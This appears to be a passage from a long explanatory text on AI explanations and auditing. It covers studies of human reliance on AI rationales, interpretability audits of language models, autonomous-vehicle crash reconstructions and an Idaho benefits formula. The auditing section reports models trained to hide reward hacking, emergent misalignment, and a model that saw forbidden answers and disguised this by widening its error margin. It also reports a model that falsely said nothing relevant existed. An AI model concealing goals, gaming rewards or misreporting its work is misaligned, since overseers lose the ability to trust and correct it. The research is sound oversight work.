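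A much larger experiment had a better result. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and explain their reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in an imitation social media feed and choose the provision of German law that each post broke. One group worked without AI. A second saw one recommended provision with a short rationale. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with no recommendation. Each person with AI help reported two illegal posts, and the AI was right about one and wrong about the other.

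| | Recommendation with rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision chosen, AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision chosen, AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time, AI right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.7-point disadvantage when it was right was not statistically significant, and the evidence that the arguments slowed people down is borderline. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the recommendation would give better results only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time.

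The advantage was greatest when the AI favoured a provision that was wrong but legally close to the correct one. Sekwenz and colleagues write that the advantage held for all three kinds of error they tested. But their statistical model implies no advantage when the AI favoured a plainly irrelevant provision (an odds ratio of 10.96 × 0.07, or about 0.8, where 1 means no difference). This is probably because people could spot that mistake under either design.

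The third group got more arguments but no recommendation, so the improvement may come mainly from not telling people what to choose. The arguments did not improve the reasons people wrote in their reports, which were about as good in all three groups.

Two-sided arguments probably worked better here than for Si and colleagues because a reader deciding whether a post counts as incitement can compare each argument with the post itself, while someone deciding whether Torre ranks third or fifth has nothing to compare the arguments with.

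### A second model as critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI trained a model to critique code written by ChatGPT. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The models are now far out of date, but the experiment shows how a critique from an unreliable critic can still be useful, because it points the reviewer to a specific line to check by reading it or running the code.

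Without such a test, a critique is just another rationale. A critique that wrongly calls a correct line faulty can mislead a reader as easily as GPT-3.5 did when it argued for a false claim. The comparison with two-sided arguments also suggests that a critique of a factual answer should come with a source. Otherwise, the reader has to choose between an answer and a critique that sound equally confident.

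### When advice worked better without reasons

Many questions people ask language models have no agreed answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) studied one such question with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. 72 experts and 156 other volunteers decided which of 48 real global health entries should advance. They worked without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendation, or with its recommendation and a rationale.

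The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on an objective criterion. On subjective criteria, it made people follow the recommendation 12 percentage points more often, and it affected experts as much as the others. One possible explanation is that screeners can check an objective criterion against the entry, but have little evidence with which to dispute a confident paragraph about its quality. Mouse tracking gives this explanation some support. People who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection overruled it more often, especially when they had the rationale, though they may have clicked more because they already doubted it.

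Versions of the study differ on how much harm the rationales did. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), people made better decisions with either kind of advice than alone, and adding a rationale made them follow the advice more without improving their decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version in which only the advice without a rationale improved decisions. With a rationale, people rejected substantially more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

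All versions report that the rationale did not improve decisions. It is less certain that the rationale made them worse. Advice without it beat working alone and advice with it did not, but that does not prove that the two kinds of advice differ from each other. The expert panel is also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

### When these aids improved checking

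People caught more wrong answers when they could check them against something other than the model's argument, such as a web page, the wording of a post or a simple sum. The check also has to be easier than the original task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading exercise in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the exercise, and people simply accepted the AI's answer.

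People also need a reason to check. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to predict which students would drop out of university, and hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In that case the AI agreed with what everyone had already decided, so they had little to gain from reading its explanation. For the same reason, people may not open a link under an answer that already sounds right.

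Money can give people a reason to rely less on AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and the AI's advice was always wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying that they did not know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers paid for right answers and penalised wrong ones, people consulted and followed the AI less and answered more accurately. However, any reason to ignore the AI would have helped in these experiments, because its advice was never right.

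Payment may also have contributed to the good results with illegal posts. Sekwenz and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £2 for correct and well-explained reports, more than the £1.60 base fee, while Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers. The bonus can't explain why arguments for and against worked better than the recommendation, because both groups could earn it, but it may have encouraged people to read the arguments. Putting the links above the rationale, so that people see the evidence first, would be cheaper than paying a bonus. Kim and colleagues suggest this but did not test it.

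## Auditing language models by examining their internal workings

An auditor of a language model looks for unwanted tendencies, such as cheating on impossible tasks or praising only certain users, which may not appear in any answer the auditor has read. The usual method is to ask the model many questions and read its replies, but this can miss a tendency that appears only in rare situations or that the model has learned not to reveal.

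Auditors with access to the network itself can also examine what it computes as it generates text. They hope this will suggest what to test, as in the search for hidden shortcuts in image models.

### Features and the sparse autoencoder

When a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. An internal feature is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

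A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It has to rebuild the activations by adding features together:

activations ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Its training penalises it for using many features at once, which is why it is called sparse. Suppose, in an invented example, that a layer has only two numbers instead of thousands, and that the autoencoder has learned three features:

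| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm | (1, 0) |
| Medicine | (0, 1) |
| Bad medical advice | (0.6, 0.8) |

If the activations are (3, 4), the autoencoder could rebuild them as either 3 × sarcasm + 4 × medicine or 5 × bad medical advice. Training favours the second because it needs only one feature.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should learn. They name each feature after training by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so a name like "bad medical advice" is an interpretation and may be wrong. They can test the name by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding 2 times the "bad medical advice" direction would change (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6). If the model then gives worse medical advice, that is some evidence that the name is right.

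### A model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model concealed. They trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are meant to reward) and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

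Four teams are too few to show which tools accounted for the results. People cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, but AI auditors can, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI auditor that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and inspect its features. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to an early guess. When many copies worked in parallel and another program combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

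Anthropic concluded that the internal tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning, so the success was not due to the internal tools alone. In one investigation, the internal tools led the auditor to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which the auditor then confirmed by testing the model. Anthropic had used the hidden-objective exercise while developing the auditor, so the success rates may overstate how well it would work on other models.

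### Comparing tools on 56 models

A test with only one hidden objective is narrow, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 different behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods of training the models not to confess, one more effective than the other. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

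An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and finished every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. These are some of the results:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat and user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
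| Chat and plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three best tools get the model to write in unusual ways, for instance by continuing a plain text instead of answering as an assistant, and don't examine its internal workings. A helper model supplies many varied prompts. This help seems to have been essential, because the same three techniques did no better than chat alone when the auditor had to write the prompts itself. The internal tools might also do better with more help, although the researchers had already filtered those tools' output heavily.

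The internal tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the auditor's success rate averaged 46.9% across five internal tools, compared with 40.2% using chat alone. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the auditor's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. This is discouraging, because auditors most need another source of evidence when a model conceals its behaviour well.

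Sparse autoencoders added little overall, but one case shows how they can help. A model had learned to criticise proposals to regulate AI, and the auditor identified this in only 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone. With the autoencoder, the auditor saw that features for AI governance and regulation were active even on general questions. It then asked the model about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 investigations. But Sheshadri and colleagues selected this case as an illustration, and the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations when it had the model continue plain texts.

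Another model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the auditor asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. As with the heatmaps of X-rays, the person reading the explanation has to recognise what it means.

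The auditor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable model might make better use of the same clues. But real audits could be harder, because one narrow behaviour that a model was trained on may leave clearer internal traces than a tendency that develops gradually in ordinary training.

### A feature behind broad misbehaviour

Models can also learn tendencies that nobody meant to teach them. After researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave much more widely.

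Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for the cause of the misbehaviour. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after the bad training and measured how much each feature's average strength had increased. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 features that had increased most and kept the ten that affected its misbehaviour most.

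The strongest of the ten was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed them. This is much better evidence than the increase alone. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made well-behaved models misbehave up to 62% of the time and returned misbehaving ones to nearly normal.

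The increase in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data to see how early the feature could give a warning. It rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared in that test when bad examples reached 25% of the data for health advice and 75% for code.

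The rise at 5% could be an early warning, but it could equally be a false alarm, since a model trained on that mixture might never do any harm. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks is a more convincing case. It also scored 0% on the main test and had a raised toxic persona feature, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. The feature therefore pointed to a real problem that the main test had missed, though more varied testing also found it.

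Retraining largely reversed the misbehaviour without using the feature. The researchers took a model that training on insecure code had misaligned and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training it on the same amount of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour remained above normal levels even after 180 steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

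Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They also tried the first step using only the training data, without the test questions. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm still ranked among the 100 that had increased most, a list short enough for a person to read through. The experiment does not show whether that person would have recognised the danger without knowing about the misbehaviour.

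### When a simpler probe works better

An auditor who already knows what to look for can read activations with a linear probe, which is simpler than an autoencoder and doesn't require one. The probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from examples that people have labelled, in this case examples of bad medical advice. In the invented example above, a probe with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 would give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, the same strength as the autoencoder's feature for bad medical advice.

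In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. They trained the detectors on 4,046 requests, some of them disguised with jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

The linear probe was almost perfect on the new requests, with an AUC of 0.999. Detectors that used the single best feature from an autoencoder were much worse. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on requests like the training examples but worse on the new kinds. The researchers had expected the feature-based detectors to handle new requests better than the probe, because a detector with only a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity to learn a shortcut. One reason they did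 worse is that the autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly and loses some of the information the detector needs.

The team decided to give research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also reported unfavourable results in *AXBENCH*, where even simple methods outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models. Results were better in an earlier experiment in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, where detectors built on features could compete with ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests about bioweapons, but the researchers warned that features added considerable complexity.

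The autoencoder did help the DeepMind researchers find a flaw in their dataset. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for them. The researchers corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can also find such flaws.

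Several commenters on the DeepMind post argued that it had tested the wrong use. One pointed out that a probe trained on people's labels is bound to be good at finding the concept those people had in mind, but the model may use a slightly different concept, which an auditor needs to know about to predict its behaviour. A comment on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* similarly says that poor detection results matter little to someone who only wants to discover features.

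Samuel Marks, who led the hidden-objective study, saw the main value of internal tools in cases where no labelled data can isolate the problem. For example, a model might output what it computes to be true, or what it predicts the user will believe. The two usually agree, so labelling answers as right or wrong would not show which one the model outputs. Marks had used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender without needing examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting certain words had also worked well in that test.

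Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious failures. The evidence supports using an autoencoder to identify what might be wrong and then a probe to monitor for it.

### What internal inspection found before release

Anthropic now uses these methods on its own models before release and reports some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In February 2026, Anthropic described experimenting with several internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, on Claude Opus 4.6. By April it was using them on a larger scale. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it regularly took samples from the model's training, flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, and had people review the most worrying ones.

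In one flagged sample, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, while a feature Anthropic labelled as guilt over wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions in other situations.

In another case, an early version of the model was told not to look at database records containing the answer to its task. It ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer, then submitted that number with a deliberately widened margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning already revealed the cover-up, so the features were mainly useful for examining the search that came before it. None of the worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

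The April card also shows that a feature's name can be misleading. When researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, an early version of the model became less likely to search for login credentials, because it more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. So an auditor who sees this feature in a transcript can't assume it is pushing the model towards the unsafe action.

Internal inspection also helped Anthropic judge how far to trust its other tests. In automated audits of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed signs that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with about 0.3% in ordinary work inside the company. Its output usually didn't mention this. When researchers suppressed the corresponding activations in an earlier version, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly. The standard audits may therefore have made the model look slightly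 better behaved than it would be in use, which would have been hard to detect from its replies alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes wider monitoring. Anthropic trained probes for the behaviours that worried it and ran them on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. It also used a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions. In one test, the model was told to search a collection of papers exhaustively, but it stopped after one search and reported that nothing relevant existed. Unlike its reply, the descriptions mentioned running out of the model's token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process, although it had 2.43 million tokens left.

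These findings affected training more clearly than release. In both cards, Anthropic says it sometimes addressed training problems that the monitoring had revealed, but never used the features or probe scores to train the model directly. When the tools showed that a version of the model was often aware of how its coding work would be graded, Anthropic studied this awareness but did not change the training. It saw no reason to think that the awareness was seriously harming the model's behaviour. Neither card's account of internal inspection says that it delayed or changed a release.

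The tools may also add little to a careful reading of the transcript. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), using thousands of unexpected behaviours in open models. In one, a model made a coding error because the names of two inputs misled it. The researchers changed part of each prompt, ran the model again and recorded whether the behaviour changed. They then asked an AI predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, whether a particular change would alter the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words.

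None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, which the predictor could already see in the transcript. It almost never described one as the cause of the other, and it sometimes misled the predictor.

Most of the case studies in system cards lack this comparison, which is like giving one group of loan officers a score and another group the score with an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, note that the behaviours they tested were simpler than those in the cards, and that a sign of deception can be worth knowing about even if it does not predict what the model will do next. They still recommend treating claims about causes as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations. For the model that stopped searching early, an auditor could remove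 the token counter or show a much larger budget. If the model still stopped after one search, the budget was probably not the reason.

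## Reconstructing an automated vehicle's decisions after a crash

An automated car logs much of what its software computes as it drives, including the objects it detects, the paths it predicts they will take and the commands it sends to the brakes and steering. The software uses these entries to choose its next action. Engineers defined the entries in advance, so investigators don't have to guess what they mean, as researchers do with features inside a language model. After a crash, investigators can work out why the car acted as it did by reading the log alongside the documents that describe the software's rules, without an explanation algorithm.

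### What the Uber car detected in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In the video from the car's forward cameras, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. From the video alone, a viewer could easily conclude that the car had detected her too late.

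The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that this was wrong. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. These are the main entries from the log:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
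|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and directly in its way |

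The log alone is not enough to explain why the software treated a walking woman as stationary, because the reason was in the software's design. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that it assigned to each type of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane, and it assigned no goal to an unknown object. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to accumulate a short history of her positions, it predicted that she would move along the next lane like traffic.

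The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone continuously as a pedestrian.

### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s², about 70% of gravitational acceleration, and limited how fast deceleration could increase to 5 m/s² per second.

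Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such an emergency, to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second, the software would check whether the hazard was real and look for another path, or the operator would take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

The delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The software still did not brake hard, because its rules allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. Instead, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down until about a second before the impact, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

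Removing the delay alone would have helped little. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full force, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. If it had begun braking at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. If the braking force had built up four times as fast, as Uber later allowed, the impact speed would have been roughly 23 mph.

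The earlier mistakes in predicting her path therefore mattered more. The NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped in time by braking as hard as possible no later than 3.5 seconds after the first detection, about 2.1 seconds before the impact.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. The NTSB told the company about safety problems during the investigation, so Uber could act before the final report appeared 20 months after the crash. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, it had made these changes:

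| At the time of the crash | After the changes |
|---|---|
| Discarded earlier positions when the classification changed | Keeps earlier positions |
| Did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk | Can predict such a crossing |
| Held back emergency braking for one second | Has no delay |
| Did not brake hard if a collision was unavoidable | Brakes hard to reduce the severity |
| Let deceleration increase by 5 m/s² per second | Lets it increase by 20 m/s² per second |
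| Switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking | Leaves both on |

Uber then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software. The new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself and had changed several things at once. The old version had never recognised her as a pedestrian, so better recognition might have prevented the crash even without the other repairs. Uber resumed testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so those tests could not show how the car would perform at 45 mph.

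One of the changes did not depend on understanding the classifications. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The software faults were only part of the NTSB's explanation. The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no such activity, and a streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her phone throughout the trip. Uber later put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring whether the one at the wheel was watching the road.

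The NTSB can subpoena records, but it still depended on Uber to interpret them. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber supplied a summary of the data and, when investigators asked, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The group that examined the system included executives from Uber and Volvo. Investigators could check the car's speed and movement against Volvo's separate recorders, but these didn't record how Uber's software had classified the woman.

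### Why the Cruise car moved again

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructed the sequence from two reviews commissioned by Cruise, one by the engineering firm Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, and it was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact. The software inferred the point of impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision. But the car's own body largely hid the woman from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and the software had last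 classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the car hit her. An error about the car's own position also contributed to the decision to move.

The car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before any remote worker could intervene. It stopped again only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

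The full video showed that the car had dragged her. The reconstruction showed that the car had also misjudged the type of collision, an error that could happen again without another driver throwing someone into its path. It also revealed two earlier missed opportunities. Almost five seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software had predicted paths for the woman and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check for collisions between other road users. The Cruise car could also have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact.

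On November 7, 2023, more than two months before Exponent's review became public, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and identified the part that detects collisions as faulty. The recall covered only what the car did after a collision, not the two missed opportunities before the crash.

Nobody could easily tell whether the fix worked. Cruise estimated that without the update a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles (Insurance Journal, 2023), and its driverless fleet was already off the road. Waymo's much larger fleet drove about two million miles a week in 2025, according to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Even at that rate, it would take 5 to 50 weeks to drive that far, so a few months without a similar crash would be weak evidence that the fix had worked.

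Cruise had the evidence long before some regulators understood what had happened. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm whose report Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Cruise planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", so its staff did not mention the dragging in most of these meetings. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video properly. Koopman adds that Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

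California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The power to demand records had been of limited use while officials did not know the vehicle had moved a second time.

The published reviews also have gaps. Cruise released Exponent's analysis with heavy redactions, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators for its report. Smith (2024) points out that the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions, although General Motors was also the firm's client.

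### A school-bus recall that left other causes

In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then passed them while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a rule meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August software release had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

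Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in incidents of its cars illegally passing school buses and found the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. It filed the recall in December and reported no collisions. Cameras on the buses could show the violations, but engineers had to analyze the software to identify which rule to change.

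Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin on December 1, two weeks after telling the school district it had fixed the problem. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the recalled defect, so its diagnosis did not account for at least eight of Austin's 20. Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

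One of the later violations had a different cause. In preliminary findings, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that stopped correctly for a bus on January 12 and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The November update may have worked as Waymo intended and still been unable to prevent this. Investigators can use the record of this exchange to tell the two causes apart, which they could not do from a count of violations alone.

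It is uncertain how well the update worked. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, though schools were closed for part of that time.

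Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses carry students, but Waymo refused. A pause would have prevented violations during those hours whatever their cause. Waymo did take this kind of precaution in 2026, when it restricted freeway driving after incidents around construction zones. Its later recall explained that the restriction was in place until Waymo could identify and address the causes. A company can make its cars safer before it understands a defect, but it needs a diagnosis to lift the restrictions safely.

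The public also has to take much of the school-bus diagnosis on trust. The school district had camera footage but no power to demand the car's internal records. NHTSA has that power and had opened an investigation in October 2025, but the published explanation comes from Waymo and does not include the logs. Waymo also left the form's separate field for the cause empty, although it described the cause elsewhere on the form.

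### When one neural network drives the car

None of the three reconstructions explains why the parts of the software that had learned from data produced the outputs they did. The NTSB did not establish why Uber's system kept reclassifying the woman. Koopman notes that Cruise's car sped up towards the pedestrian when she first crossed its lane because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, but the timeline doesn't explain that prediction. Waymo's recall report does not explain why the company's new prediction method was wrong about school buses.

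Engineers could still fix rules that people had written around the learned parts, such as those for discarding an object's earlier positions or moving out of a bus's way. If one large neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, there may be no such rule to correct and no log entry labelling an object as a "bicycle". Investigators could still use the images and the car's speed and commands to establish that it had not braked for a visible pedestrian, but they could not tell whether the network had failed to detect her or had predicted that she would stop.

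One proposed solution is to train the network to report the objects it detects and the paths it predicts alongside its driving commands. This could produce a table like the one from Tempe, but the table would explain the driving only if the commands depended on those reports. A network could correctly report a pedestrian and still steer as though she were not there. Written reasons for each manoeuvre have the same weakness. So does a linear probe that finds a pedestrian in the network's activations, because the network may not use that information to decide whether to brake.

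Replaying the crash with changes would be a stronger test. In a case like Tempe, investigators could remove the bicycle from the recorded images and rerun the network. If the car in the replay then braked four seconds before the impact, the bicycle probably caused the error. They could also move the woman to a crosswalk or make the road brighter. The edited images would have to be realistic, and a simulator would have to estimate what the woman would have done once the car slowed down. Investigators would also need the sensor recordings and the exact version of the network, so regulators would have to require companies to keep both.

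Repairing the network would be harder than finding the cause. Engineers would probably have to retrain it, which could change how it drives in other situations, so they would need to test it on the crash and many other recorded situations. They could also add a separate emergency braking system, like the one Uber had switched off in its Volvo. Such a system can stop the car even if nobody knows why the main network failed.

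## Challenging automated cuts to public benefits

People whose benefits are cut often get only a letter stating the new amount. In 2011, Idaho sent such letters to adults with developmental disabilities. They relied on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, to pay for the help they needed to live at home. According to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News, the state cut some budgets by as much as 42%. In *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, Stanley (2017) interviewed their lawyer, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). When Eppink asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, officials replied that it was a trade secret.

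The secret formula was a statistical one in a spreadsheet, not a neural network. It is still relevant to explanations of AI decisions because the state had derived it from data and used it to set budgets automatically, and no official could explain it. It is also an easy case for disclosure, because anyone who has the formula can follow every step and be sure the explanation is faithful. The difficulties that claimants still had must therefore have come from something other than the model's complexity.

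### How Idaho calculated a budget

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) in the resulting case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, describes the method. An assessor visited each participant, usually with a relative or guardian present, and filled in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. The assessor then entered the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed amount and added or subtracted dollars for each answer. For a claimant known as K.C., the calculation began:

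$24,476.75 (starting amount) − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

Further additions and subtractions produced the final budget. This is the same kind of model as Dana's score sheet. The software put the result into a notice, and the state attached a copy of the itemised sheet, which gave K.C. a complete and faithful feature attribution in dollars.

### Why the itemised sheet was not enough

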